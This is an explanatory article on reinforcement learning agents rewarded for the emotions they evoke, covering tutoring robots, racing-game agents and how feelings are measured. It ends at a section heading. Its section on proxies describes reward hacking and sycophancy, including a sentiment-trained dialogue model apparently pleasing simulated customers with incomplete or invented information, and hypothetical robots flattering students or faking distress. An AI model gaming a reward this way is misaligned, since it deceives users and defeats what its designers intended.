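# Reinforcement learning that rewards the emotions an agent evokes

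## What does it mean to reward an agent for the feelings it causes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts it learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers usually base the reward on progress at a task, such as scoring points in a video game, solving an equation, or putting a parcel on the right shelf. A smaller body of research bases it on the emotions the agent evokes, so the agent is rewarded when a child smiles, when a player's excitement rises, or when a program simulating a customer reports a better mood.

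### How reinforcement learning works

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor, γ, that sets how much later rewards count. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

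*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes a furry robot, about the size of a teddy bear, that sat with preschool children while they learned Spanish words on a tablet. The robot's state combined four facts about the child: whether the face looked negative, neutral or positive; whether the child seemed engaged; whether the child had touched the tablet in the last five seconds; and whether the last answer was right. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. The robot could choose one of six emotional displays, ranging from a cheer to a yawn, or do nothing. Its policy was in effect a table that gave a preferred action for each of the 24 states.

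An agent does not simply go for the largest next reward. It tries to maximise the expected sum of all the rewards to come, and the longer a reward takes to arrive, the less it counts:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. An agent will accept a low or even negative reward now to get a higher one later if its γ is near 1, but not if it is near 0.

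Many algorithms estimate a value Q(s,a), the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The difference between this total and the old estimate is the temporal-difference error, and the agent moves its estimate a fraction of the way toward the total. Under suitable conditions on learning rate and exploration, the estimates converge to the optimal values, and the best policy is then to take the action with the highest Q in each state. This procedure doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so a researcher can reward the agent for smiles instead of points without changing the rest of the program.

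### Task reward and affective reward

A task reward, r(s,a), is a number that measures progress on a task. It depends on the situation, s, and the agent's action, a, and anyone with a full log of the session could compute it. An affective reward depends on how a person reacts to what the agent does. An instrument converts the reaction, e, into a reward, f(e). The reaction depends on s and a, but also on who the person is and how their day is going. If no person is present, an affect model, a program fitted to data from people, can predict the reaction. In conversation, a simulated user, usually a language model playing a person, can report one.

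Affect here means emotion broadly, including moods and bodily excitement. Psychologists often describe it on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how intense or activated it is. Moerland and colleagues give the example of fear, which has high arousal and negative valence. The scheme is coarse, and critics complain that it has trouble separating anger from disgust. The designer's choice of scale still matters, because an agent rewarded only for arousal does as well by frightening people as by delighting them.

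The Spanish robot's reward was purely affective. Software estimated valence and engagement from the child's face, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the reward was 0.4 times valence plus 0.6 times engagement. The formula had no term for words learned, but the risk was limited because a cartoon toucan on the tablet did the teaching and none of the robot's seven actions could skip a lesson. Gordon and colleagues found that positive valence rose between the first and last sessions for children whose robot continued learning, and fell for children whose robot kept its initial policy.

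Other designs mix the two kinds of reward. The robot in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) can change its facial display and the difficulty of a game. Its reward has two components, a game score and an emotion score, each between −1 and 1.

### Why anyone would want this

Someone who sets out to comfort a patient, amuse a friend or keep an audience in suspense succeeds when the other person feels comforted, amused or tense. Counting the jokes told or monsters placed can't establish whether that happened. Game designers encountered this problem early. In *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024) list earlier programs that generated levels for fun, tension or frustration, and present their own agent, which builds racetracks piece by piece so that a driver's predicted arousal follows a curve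 chosen in advance. In their data from more than a hundred players of one racing game, two groups both performed well, but reported excitement climbed throughout the race in one group, while in the other it jumped at the start and then sank. A reward based on points would have treated the two groups alike.

The other motive is to evoke emotions as a means to another goal, such as learning. Gordon and colleagues argue that a discouraged child stops paying attention, and that well-chosen teaching material then does little good. The motive affects how to judge a robot's success, because getting laughs is the job of a comedian's robot but doesn't show whether a tutor's robot has taught anything.

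### A tutoring robot with two actions

Suppose a tutoring robot can do one of two things. It can set a hard exercise, which yields 0.6 units of learning and a 0.3 chance of a smile. Or it can tell a joke, which yields 0.1 units of learning and a 0.8 chance of a smile. The designer puts a weight w on the smile and 1 − w on learning. The expected rewards are:

- hard exercise: 0.3w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.3w
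- joke: 0.8w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.7w

The exercise and the joke both score 0.45 when w = 0.5. The best policy switches abruptly at that point, from setting exercises every time (0.48 against 0.38 at w = 0.4) to telling jokes every time (0.52 against 0.42 at w = 0.6). A designer who raises w slightly past 0.5, hoping for a slightly jollier lesson, gets only jokes. A more detailed state would make the change more gradual, since a bored child and a keen one would call for different actions, but within any one state the best action would still switch at a threshold.

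Measurement errors move the threshold. If the camera overcounts smiles at jokes and records 0.9 instead of 0.8, the threshold falls to about w = 0.45. A designer who had set w = 0.48 so that the agent would choose exercises would find it choosing jokes instead.

*Go-Blend Behavior and Affect* (Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) used a weighted sum of this form for an agent that plays an arcade game. Its affect term rewards the agent for matching the arousal that human players reported, so more excitement is not automatically better. The storytelling robot in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, which Park, Grover and colleagues tried in 2019 with children aged four to six, is closer to the imaginary tutor. Its reward was half engagement and half learning, but the reason for the balance was the reverse of the one in the example. With a reward for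 learning alone, the robot would always have picked the story with the hardest language, and the engagement term kept it from doing so.

The learning half of that reward ranged from −100, when the child's retelling of the story reused nothing from the robot's sentence, to +100, when the child reused a phrase with an unfamiliar word and grammar at or above the child's own level. The engagement half depended on how animated the child's face was and whether the child had answered the robot's question. The robot lost 25 points if a very animated child gave no answer and gained 25 if a flat-faced child answered, so it could not earn this part of the reward just by entertaining the child.

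Few studies show what happens when an agent's reward depends entirely on the feelings it causes. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes close, using a language model that helps customers find and book what they need. A simulated customer answered each of the model's replies and showed an emotion, which was scored +1, 0 or −1. Before reinforcement learning, the model completed 54.7% of the tasks and average sentiment was 0.342. Training on sentiment alone raised sentiment to 0.404 but cut task success to 49.0%. Training on both sentiment and task success raised success to 58.0%, slightly more than training on success alone, with sentiment at 0.352.

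That is the tutoring robot's dilemma in a working system, but it did not appear with every model. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker language model, sentiment-only training raised task success slightly, from 47.5% to 49.8%. How much the two rewards conflict seems to depend on the model as well as on the weights. All these figures come from simulated customers.

### Proxies, reward hacking and sycophancy

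A smile is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. The designer of a tutoring robot may use smiles as a proxy for enjoyment, and enjoyment as a proxy for learning. Either proxy can fail, because children also smile out of politeness or nerves, and a happy child may be learning nothing.

Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Feng and colleagues suspect that their sentiment-only model did something like this, because it could apparently please the simulated customer with incomplete or invented information. Sycophancy, or pleasing the user with unjustified agreement or praise, is a form of reward hacking that is easy in conversation. A student told that a weak essay is brilliant may well feel better, and an agent trained on an affective reward would be rewarded for that.

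A chatbot can become sycophantic without being rewarded for the emotions it evokes. Companies commonly train chatbots on approval. People pick the reply they prefer from each pair, and the model learns to produce replies like the ones they picked. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, object that this training shows the model which phrases get high ratings, but not whether its comforting words helped anybody. Approval is therefore an indirect measure of emotion. A reader can approve of an unwelcome truth, or enjoy a reply and still rate it as poor advice. The time people spend with a product is an even less reliable measure, because people also scroll when they are anxious.

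### Simulated emotions, emotion recognition and smiles as feedback

Much of the literature on emotion and reinforcement learning studies agents with simulated emotions of their own, rather than the emotions agents evoke in people. Moerland and colleagues' survey covers 52 papers on such agents. In that work, a programmer derives an "emotion" from the agent's own situation, such as how far an internal need like energy has strayed from its proper level, how new an event is, or how much it helps the agent's goals. The emotion may then speed up learning or show people what is going on inside the machine. The survey sets aside human emotion as a teaching signal, calling it a separate topic with few papers. Five years later, *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) still described the use of human-annotated emotions in training as relatively unexplored.

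In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) gave a simulated cleaning robot a signal called Insight, which is the average size of the temporal-difference error over the last five steps. It ignores the error's sign, so bad surprises count as much as good ones. The signal is high when the robot is learning a lot, and it is meant to reassure a human teacher who sees the robot fail and concludes that it is learning nothing. On average, Insight was highest at the vases the robot was supposed not to break, because the robot soon avoided them and its estimates there never settled. Calculating Insight doesn't require a person's reaction, whereas an affective reward needs someone to react, or at least a model of someone.

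A robot can both simulate emotions and be rewarded for the emotions it evokes. The Spanish robot's yawns and cheers were actions that simulated emotions, and its reward came from the child's facial reaction. Hilpert and colleagues see a risk that a robot like this could display distress or satisfaction to get more feedback from its teacher.

Emotion recognition is a related but separate task. *Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023) divides the field's work into a loop of four phases: eliciting an emotion, sensing its signs, detecting which emotion it is, and adapting the game in response. A program that only recognises emotions stops at detection, even if its training includes reinforcement learning. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to improve a program that names emotions without a fixed list of labels, and its experiments found that length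 penalties helped against reward hacking. Such a program does well when it labels a grieving face as grieving, even though the person's grief is unchanged. An affective reward often uses a recogniser to measure the emotion, but the agent gains only if the feeling changes or appears to.

Affective reward is hardest to distinguish from the use of a face as evidence of how a task is going. *Q-Learning with Basic Emotions* (2016) describes a robot that, as it learns, treats a person's positive expressions as extra reward and negative ones as extra punishment. The code for this can be identical to the code for an affective reward, and the difference is in what the designer wants. Suppose a robot is learning to carry cups, drops one, and its teacher laughs. The laugh is a misleading signal if the designer wants the robot to carry cups, but a correct one if the designer wants it to be funny. The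 learning algorithm receives the same number in both cases, so if dropped cups keep getting laughs, the robot will learn to drop them whatever the designer wanted.

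## How is a feeling turned into a number?

What an agent learns from an affective reward depends on how researchers measure the feeling. They ask people how they feel, film their faces, record their voices, measure the sweat on their skin, or analyse what they write. Each of these signals reflects the feeling imperfectly. What a person feels at one moment also only partly reflects how well that person is doing overall, and the people who supplied the data only partly represent the people the agent will serve.

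### Asking people to trace their feelings

The most direct method is to ask people what they felt. Game studies often do this with *RankTrace* (Lopes, Yannakakis and Liapis, 2017). A person plays a game, then watches a recording of the session and turns a wheel as a chosen feeling grows or fades. The software takes four readings a second and draws them as a line, so the person can compare the present moment with earlier ones. The wheel has no upper or lower limit; in a pilot version with limits, several people wanted to go past the end of the scale.

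Barthet and colleagues used traces of this kind for their racetrack-building agent. They cut each trace into three-second windows, averaged the readings in each window and compared each average with the previous one. A change of more than 0.15 counted as an increase or a decrease, and anything smaller as stable. They dropped the stable windows and scored increases as 1 and decreases as 0. A nearest-neighbour model then predicts the score for a new situation from the most similar moments in the data. The agent's reward is higher the closer the predicted trace is to the designer's target.

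A trace covers only the feeling the researcher asked about, and it comes from someone watching a video of the game rather than playing it. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on faces and feelings, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) add that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and that some can't put their emotions into words.

### More or less than a moment ago

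"Increase" and "decrease" are ordinal labels, which give an order but no amounts. An absolute label places a moment on a fixed scale, such as 0.7 out of 1, or in a class such as "high". Many researchers now prefer ordinal labels for emotion. Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2021) make the case in *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, drawing on an old psychological theory that people judge each experience against a baseline formed by earlier ones. The baseline shifts, so a rating of 7 early in a session may not mean the same as a 7 near the end.

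Raters using an older tool with a fixed scale agreed almost perfectly on the average valence of recordings that each kept to one emotion (0.963, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the emotion changed during a recording, reliability fell to 0.53 for valence and 0.69 for arousal, on a measure where 0.7 usually counts as acceptable. In studies of emotional intensity, asking people which of two cases was stronger, and by how much, gave reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for numerical ratings.

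Suppose Ana and Ben play the same horror level and each trace their tension. A noise startles them, the level goes quiet, and then a monster appears and frightens Ben far more than Ana. A researcher rescales each trace so that its lowest reading becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, and calls anything above 0.5 high.

| Moment | Ana's wheel | Ana rescaled | Ben's wheel | Ben rescaled | Absolute labels | Ordinal labels |
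|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | both low | none yet |
| Noise | 7 | 0.83 | 7 | 0.25 | Ana high, Ben low | both up |
| Quiet | 3 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.05 | both low | both down |
| Monster | 8 | 1 | 22 | 1 | both high | both up |

Ana and Ben turned the wheel by the same amount at the noise, but the absolute labels put them in opposite classes because Ben's later fright compressed the earlier part of his trace. Their ordinal labels match throughout. However, ordinal labels discard the size of a change, so Ana's rise of 5 at the monster and Ben's rise of 19 both become "up". If an agent earned a point for every "up" and lost nothing for decreases, it would get no points for keeping a player steadily delighted, and would do better to let the delight fade now and then so that it could rise again.

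### From a face to a reward

Software that reads faces starts by detecting movements. The standard vocabulary, the Facial Action Coding System, gives each movement a number, such as 12 for the lip corners pulling up and 6 for the cheeks rising. According to Barrett and colleagues, the best programs of the late 2010s agreed with human coders about 90% of the time on well-lit, posed pictures from unfamiliar collections. In a 2017 contest on everyday images, accuracy was below 83%. Software can get better at detecting movements without getting better at inferring what a person feels. Some researchers who use the software don't infer feelings from its output. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, for example, treats its facial scores only as measurements of outward appearance.

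A designer can write the rule that converts feelings into a reward by hand or have a model learn it from data. Gordon and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, rewarding their Spanish-teaching robot with a weighted sum of valence and engagement. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used data from 17 people who watched a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. A neural network then learned to predict which reward the taxi had just received from the viewers' facial movements and nods.

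To find out how much information the faces held, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the films with the objects disguised and ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, they averaged 0.209. Only one, who scored 0.569, beat guessing by a margin unlikely to be luck. According to Cui and colleagues, the task is hard because a reaction may come late or before the event it concerns, some expressions last less than half a second, and the person may be reacting to something else in the room.

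### People who smile when they are frustrated

*Acted vs. natural frustration and delight* (Hoque and Picard, 2011) compared pretended feelings with real ones. In the first experiment, 15 office workers described a frustrating experience and a delightful one to a cartoon figure on a screen, and were encouraged to show the emotion. In the second, 27 graduate students at MIT filled in a web form that the researchers had designed to frustrate them. The form rejected dates for not matching a format it had never specified, required at least 500 characters of autobiography, and ended with nearly unsolvable distorted-text puzzles. A large timer ran throughout, beside a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The students then explained to the camera why they had been so slow. Afterwards they watched a video of a laughing baby and told a funny story.

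About 90% of the office workers did not smile while acting out frustration, but about 90% of the students smiled while frustrated, even though they later said the form had frustrated them a good deal. Politeness doesn't easily explain the students' smiles, because each student was alone in the room. The best of five computer classifiers correctly labelled expressions as frustration, delight or neutral in 88% of the acted clips but only 48% of the natural ones. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 38% on the natural clips.

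The samples were small, and MIT graduate students may be more used to smiling through frustration than most people. But an agent that designed web forms and was rewarded for each smile could have earned a high reward for this frustrating one. Facial expressions may provide better evidence than a count of smiles. Alabama Public Radio's *Did you know most people smile when they are frustrated?* describes a follow-up in which people were bad at telling frustrated smiles from delighted ones, while a program that used the study's findings, including the timing of smiles, did better.

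### The dispute over what faces reveal

Barrett and colleagues asked how often people make the face commonly associated with an emotion, such as a scowl for anger. They cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, and the strength of the expression had a correlation of 0.31 with the measure of emotion. That beats chance for most emotions, but people usually didn't make the expected face. Inferring an emotion from a face can also go wrong, because people scowl when they are concentrating too, as Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science in *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. A tutoring robot that read scowls as anger might therefore back off while a pupil was working hard.

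Smiling also depends on whether a person is interacting with others. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled with raised cheeks, which many people regard as a sign of real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than how happy the winner felt.

Durán and Fernández-Dols, who also carried out the earlier meta-analysis, reported similar figures in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They found a co-occurrence effect of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones counted, and a correlation of 0.30 between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite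 conclusion from the same data. It argued that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and would have been larger if the analysis had included studies of amusement and studies that compared each person with themselves.

Much of this is a disagreement about what counts as a strong effect. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a psychological theory, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation, which is very little if a robot has to judge one child's reaction to one joke.

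Facial expressions seem to predict feelings much better when averaged across people. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. The average facial reaction to a video predicted the average feeling people reported, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, but one person's face predicted feelings only modestly. These results may be somewhat inflated because participants were told to use their faces expressively, after people in a pilot said they had held back. The first author works at Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-reading software.

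Reinforcement learning averages over many reactions too, so it can tolerate a lot of random error. Suppose a robot can tell a good joke that delights 80% of listeners or a poor one that delights 40%. Suppose also that listeners smile 22% of the time when delighted, which is the average from the meta-analysis, and 10% of the time when not. The good joke then gets a smile about 20% of the time and the poor one about 15%. Over a few thousand tellings, the robot will learn to choose the good joke. Now suppose the poor joke is at the listener's expense, and half of those who don't enjoy it smile from embarrassment. It then gets a smile about 39% of the time, and more data only makes the robot more likely to choose it. The frustrated smiles that Hoque and Picard studied cause this kind of systematic error.

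Recent studies suggest that automated face readers measure some feelings more accurately than others. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* found strong correlations between positive facial scores and self-rated joy, but none between negative facial scores and self-rated sadness. In *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, which had 40 participants, happy-expression scores were unrelated to how pleasant people found what they saw (a correlation of −0.08). Joy seems to show on the face more reliably than sadness or mild pleasure. If so, an agent rewarded according to face readings would learn to evoke the feelings that show on the face.

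### Voice, laughter and sweat

Software can extract pitch, loudness, pauses and rhythm from a voice. A classifier turns these into a probability that the speaker is, say, delighted, and that probability can serve as the reward. Hoque and Picard used 15 such features, but always together with 25 features of the face, so their results don't show how well the voice features would work alone. The method also can't work while a person is silent.

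Laughter is easy to turn into a reward because an agent can earn a point for each laugh, but it is about as ambiguous as a smile. When Hoque and Picard piloted their web form, most people laughed out of embarrassment at the first request to talk to the camera or gave a very brief answer, so they added a second question and discarded the answers to the first.

Sweat changes how well the skin conducts electricity, and a wristband can record this several times a second. The signal has a slowly drifting level and short bursts that follow events. A designer could reward an agent for the bursts that come a few seconds after its actions. These bursts are a sign of arousal, but they don't show whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, or which emotion it is. Barrett and colleagues report that skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and that no bodily or brain measure,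 alone or in combination, reliably distinguishes one emotion from the others.

Lopes and colleagues used the bursts to test their wheel. Fourteen people played a horror game while wearing a wristband and afterwards traced their tension. The average height of the trace had almost no correlation with the bursts. The average rate of change did correlate with them, which supports ordinal labels, but the correlation never exceeded 0.186. Lopes and colleagues treated skin conductance as the ground truth for judging the traces, but given Barrett and colleagues' review, it is another imperfect proxy. We therefore can't tell from the weak correlation whether the fault lies in the traces or in skin conductance.

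### Text, and language models as judges

Chatbots already receive their users' words, so the sentiment of those words is the easiest signal to collect. Feng and colleagues used their simulated customer's sentiment as a reward. In other designs, a simulated user reports an emotion score directly.

Language models are good at labelling emotion in text. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis, 2025) cites work in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, accurately rated the valence and arousal of a standard set of short texts, and other work in which small models, after extra training, recognised shame with 84% accuracy. Readers supply the reference ratings for such a standard set, so a good score means that the model's ratings match theirs, which may differ from what the writer felt. People thank a chatbot out of habit, joke when they are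 upset, and leave without typing anything when they have had enough.

Melhart and colleagues tested whether a language model could also replace the person turning the wheel. Five people had used RankTrace to trace their engagement with 80 one-minute clips from 20 first-person shooting games. The models saw two still frames, three seconds apart, and had to answer whether engagement had gone up or down. The test used only moments where most of the viewers agreed on the direction.

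The score was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to rises and falls, so a model that always chooses the more common answer scores only about 0.37. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.57 from the frames alone and 0.60 after seeing worked examples from the same game. Results varied widely between games, and one small open model reached 0.89 in its best case. Most of the models beat the conventional image classifiers that the researchers trained for comparison.

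A coin toss would get about 0.5, so these scores are less impressive than the comparison with 0.37 suggests. The six language models averaged 0.50 from the frames alone. But they had no sound and saw no motion between the two frames, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to how well those models would do.

The errors may not be random either. The models tended to do better on games with bright, stylised graphics than on dark, realistic ones, although the differences between games were not statistically significant. If a model's output depends on the look of a scene, an agent that builds game levels could raise its reward by changing the colours.

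### A feeling now and a life going well

The human viewers in that experiment had read a definition linking high engagement with "tension, excitement, and readiness", which also describes someone dreading the next scene. Players want dread from a horror game, but it would be a failure in a chatbot for anxious people, so even a perfect measure of tension would not show whether an agent had succeeded.

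The time scale of the measurements is also a problem. Barthet and colleagues' labels compare one three-second window with the next. Lopes and colleagues recorded horror sessions that lasted about a minute and a half on average. But a pupil may be frustrated by a problem for ten minutes and glad of it a week later. Even an agent with a high discount factor can't count that later gladness if the measurements stop when the session ends.

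A designer could ask people how they are doing a week or a month later and reward the agent for the answer. That would give one number for hundreds or thousands of actions, with little to show which ones helped. Everything else in the person's life would also affect the number. A smile comes within seconds, so it is much easier to learn from.

### The people measured and the people served

Most of these datasets come from small or unusual groups. Hoque and Picard studied frustrated smiles in 27 MIT graduate students, 22 of them men. Lopes and colleagues had 14 players. Cowen and colleagues surveyed many more people, 1,332 in English but only 61 in Japanese. They found that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the West even when they accompanied similar feelings. A detector with one fixed threshold for a smile would therefore give an agent different rewards for the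 same amusement in the two places.

Cui and colleagues expect that a reaction model fitted to a particular user would work better than one fitted to everybody, and might protect groups that the original data left out. But each user has to supply enough reactions for the model to learn from. Barthet and colleagues instead sorted players into three clusters by their scores and arousal traces, and fitted a separate model to each cluster. Two of the clusters were the skilled players whose excitement ran in opposite directions, so a single average would have described neither. Somebody still has to decide which cluster a new player belongs to, and if they guess wrong, the agent would build tracks for another kind of player.

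## What do game agents learn when excitement is the reward?

An agent can need millions of actions to learn a game, and no one would sit through that many while reporting how each one felt. In the racing game used in most of this research, one training run took up to 12.5 million actions of a quarter of a second each, or about 36 days of non-stop driving. Researchers at the University of Malta therefore trained their agents on reactions people had already recorded.

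The recordings come from a dataset called AGAIN (Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN). Its 124 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, played nine short games and traced their own arousal. It contains about 1,100 videos, each with a log of what was happening in the game. With these records, a program can estimate how excited a human player would have been in the agent's place. The first agents' rewards depended on this estimate rather than on the feelings of anyone watching the agent.

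### How Go-Blend works

Barthet and colleagues call their algorithm Go-Blend. It is a version of Go-Explore, an algorithm known for superhuman play at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 game in which points are so rare that most learning programs struggle to find any. Such programs can forget the way back to a promising place, or random trial actions can throw them off course before they reach it. Go-Explore avoids both problems by storing the places it has reached and the exact actions that led there. It repeats four steps:

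1. **Choose.** The program picks an entry, called a cell, from an archive of game states it has already reached. In the basic version, every cell has the same chance.
2. **Return.** It gets back to that state by replaying the stored actions. This works because the researchers made the game deterministic, so the same actions always have the same result.
3. **Explore.** It takes a series of random actions from there. In the racing game it took 25, and it pressed each key about as often as human players had.
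4. **Update.** If the program reaches a state that is not in the archive, it adds it. If the state is already there, the new route replaces the old one when it has a higher reward, or the same reward with fewer actions.

After 500,000 rounds, the researchers keep the route with the best reward.

A cell is a coarse description of the game state. In the racing game, it records whether the car is slow or fast, which of six directions it faces, its part of the track, its lap, and whether an opponent is close. That allows 4,800 cells in a two-lap race. Many routes lead to the same cell, but the archive keeps only the best one, and later exploration starts from there. The best route is a fast one when the reward is for points and an exciting one when it is for arousal.

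Go-Blend produces a fixed sequence of actions rather than a policy that can respond to surprises. Go-Explore has an optional second stage that trains such a policy, but Barthet and colleagues left it out of their Go-Blend studies. Their racing agents would probably fail if an opponent's car behaved differently than in training.

### From similar moments to a reward

To estimate arousal in the racing game, the program describes the agent's situation with 32 numbers, such as its speed, its score and its distance from other cars. It searches the records from human players for the five moments with the most similar numbers and averages the arousal players reported at those moments, giving the most similar ones more weight.

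Suppose the five moments lie at distances 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 from the agent's situation, and the players reported arousal of 0.80, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.66. If each weight is 1 divided by the distance, the estimate is 0.62. Barthet and colleagues rescaled every player's trace to run from 0 to 1, so their data can contain the distortion that put Ana and Ben in opposite classes.

An agent can earn its reward by making this estimate as high as possible, or by matching a target. For matching, Barthet and colleagues used the similarity formula

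S = (1 − |h − t|)²

where h is the agent's estimated arousal and t is the target, the average arousal of a chosen group of players at the same point in time. If h = 0.62 and t = 0.50, the gap is 0.12 and S = 0.88² = 0.774.

Barthet and colleagues squared the similarity to penalise poor matches more harshly, but the squared value falls fastest near a perfect match. Increasing the gap from 0 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.19, while increasing the gap from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by only 0.09. For the same average gap, an agent therefore does slightly better by matching some moments exactly and missing others than by being a little off throughout.

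They built three rewards for matching:

- The averaged reward is the mean of S over the race so far.
- The uncertainty reward divides each S by 1 + σ before averaging, where σ is the standard deviation of the five players' arousal values. In the example σ is about 0.11, so 0.774 falls to about 0.70. This favours situations in which players felt much the same.
- The confidence reward is +1 if the gap is smaller than the 95% confidence interval of the target, and −1 otherwise. A gap of 0.12 earns +1 if the interval extends 0.15 either side of the target, and −1 if it extends only 0.10.

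### An arcade game with two rewards

The first Go-Blend study, from 2021, used *Endless Runner*, a simple game with 112 human sessions in AGAIN. The player switches a running character between two lanes, collects coins and loses 10 points for each obstacle hit. Barthet and colleagues rewarded the agent with a weighted sum of its score and its match with the average player's arousal. They estimated arousal from a single similar moment rather than five, and did not square the similarity.

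| Weight on arousal | Game score (1 = best possible) | Match with human arousal (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Random actions | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Human players | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The agent scored about as well as people even when arousal had three quarters of the weight in its reward. Its score collapsed only when it got no reward for points.

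The arousal reward did little to encourage good play, because an agent pressing keys at random matched human arousal better than one that gave equal weight to matching arousal and playing well. Barthet and colleagues concluded that the matching task was too easy. The game followed nearly the same sequence of situations each time, and the arousal model probably returned only a narrow range of values. They then moved on to a faster game with more ways to fail.

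### Maximising excitement in a racing game

*Solid Rally* is a race against three computer-driven cars. Each lap has eight checkpoints worth a point each, so two laps can earn 16 points. In the 2022 study, Barthet and colleagues chose the 27 best players from 108 human sessions as their experts. All 27 scored 16 points within 88.25 seconds. The experts' average arousal trace was the target for the matching agents. The researchers trained each agent three times, gave it 90 seconds to drive, and averaged the results.

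| Reward | Score out of 16 | Average arousal | Agreement with experts' arousal (1 = identical) | Share of possible cells found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12.3 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 72% |
| Maximum arousal | 3.0 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 47% |
| Matching, averaged | 11.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Matching, uncertainty | 9.3 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Matching, confidence | 8.0 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 60% |

The agent that maximised arousal had the highest average arousal and the worst score. It swerved abruptly even when it was well positioned on the track, spent 60% of its time off the road, and did not finish the first lap. Barthet and colleagues suspect that players had marked their own mistakes as highly arousing, probably because the mistakes were frustrating, and that the agent was recreating them. Being off the road had a correlation of 0.38 with reported arousal, which fits this explanation. But arousal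 traces can't show whether players were frustrated or enjoying themselves.

The agent with the averaged matching reward stayed on the road through the bends. Its most arousing moments came on a loop that turns the car upside down, which the researchers also found exciting as players. It scored 11.0 (95% confidence interval ±2.4), although its reward included no points for passing checkpoints. The score maximiser scored 12.3, which is within that interval, so the gap between the two agents is uncertain. Neither drove as well as the experts.

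Matching may have helped partly because the target level of excitement depends on elapsed time. Experts reached each part of the track at about the same time, so a slow agent will often be somewhere calm when the target is high. The matching agent also explored more of the game than the score maximiser, which received no guidance between checkpoints. Barthet and colleagues even found a route in one of the matching agent's archives that scored higher than the score maximiser's best.

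The confidence reward gives less guidance, because a small miss and a large one both receive −1. The agent trained on it drove at 25 units per second, compared with 33 for the agent trained on the averaged reward. It also spent less time off the road, 16% compared with 32%. Its low score therefore seems to come from caution rather than mistakes.

### Using arousal to decide where to explore

Arousal can also guide the search without being the reward. In another experiment, Barthet and colleagues rewarded the agent only for points but made it more likely to choose a cell from the archive if the route to that cell had matched the experts' arousal well. It would choose a route with a matching reward of 0.8 twice as often as one with 0.4.

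The average score rose from 12.33 to 13.33. A variant that also favoured cells the program had rarely visited scored 12.67. Agents with arousal-guided selection spent 28% and 26% of their time off the road, compared with 34% for agents without it, and drove no more slowly.

Barthet and colleagues present this as support for the somatic marker hypothesis, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's proposal that emotions help people make decisions. The evidence is slight. Each average comes from three runs, and the confidence intervals for 12.33 and 13.33 overlap. The arousal data also came from experts, so the program may simply have learned from it where good drivers go.

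### The same reward with weaker players

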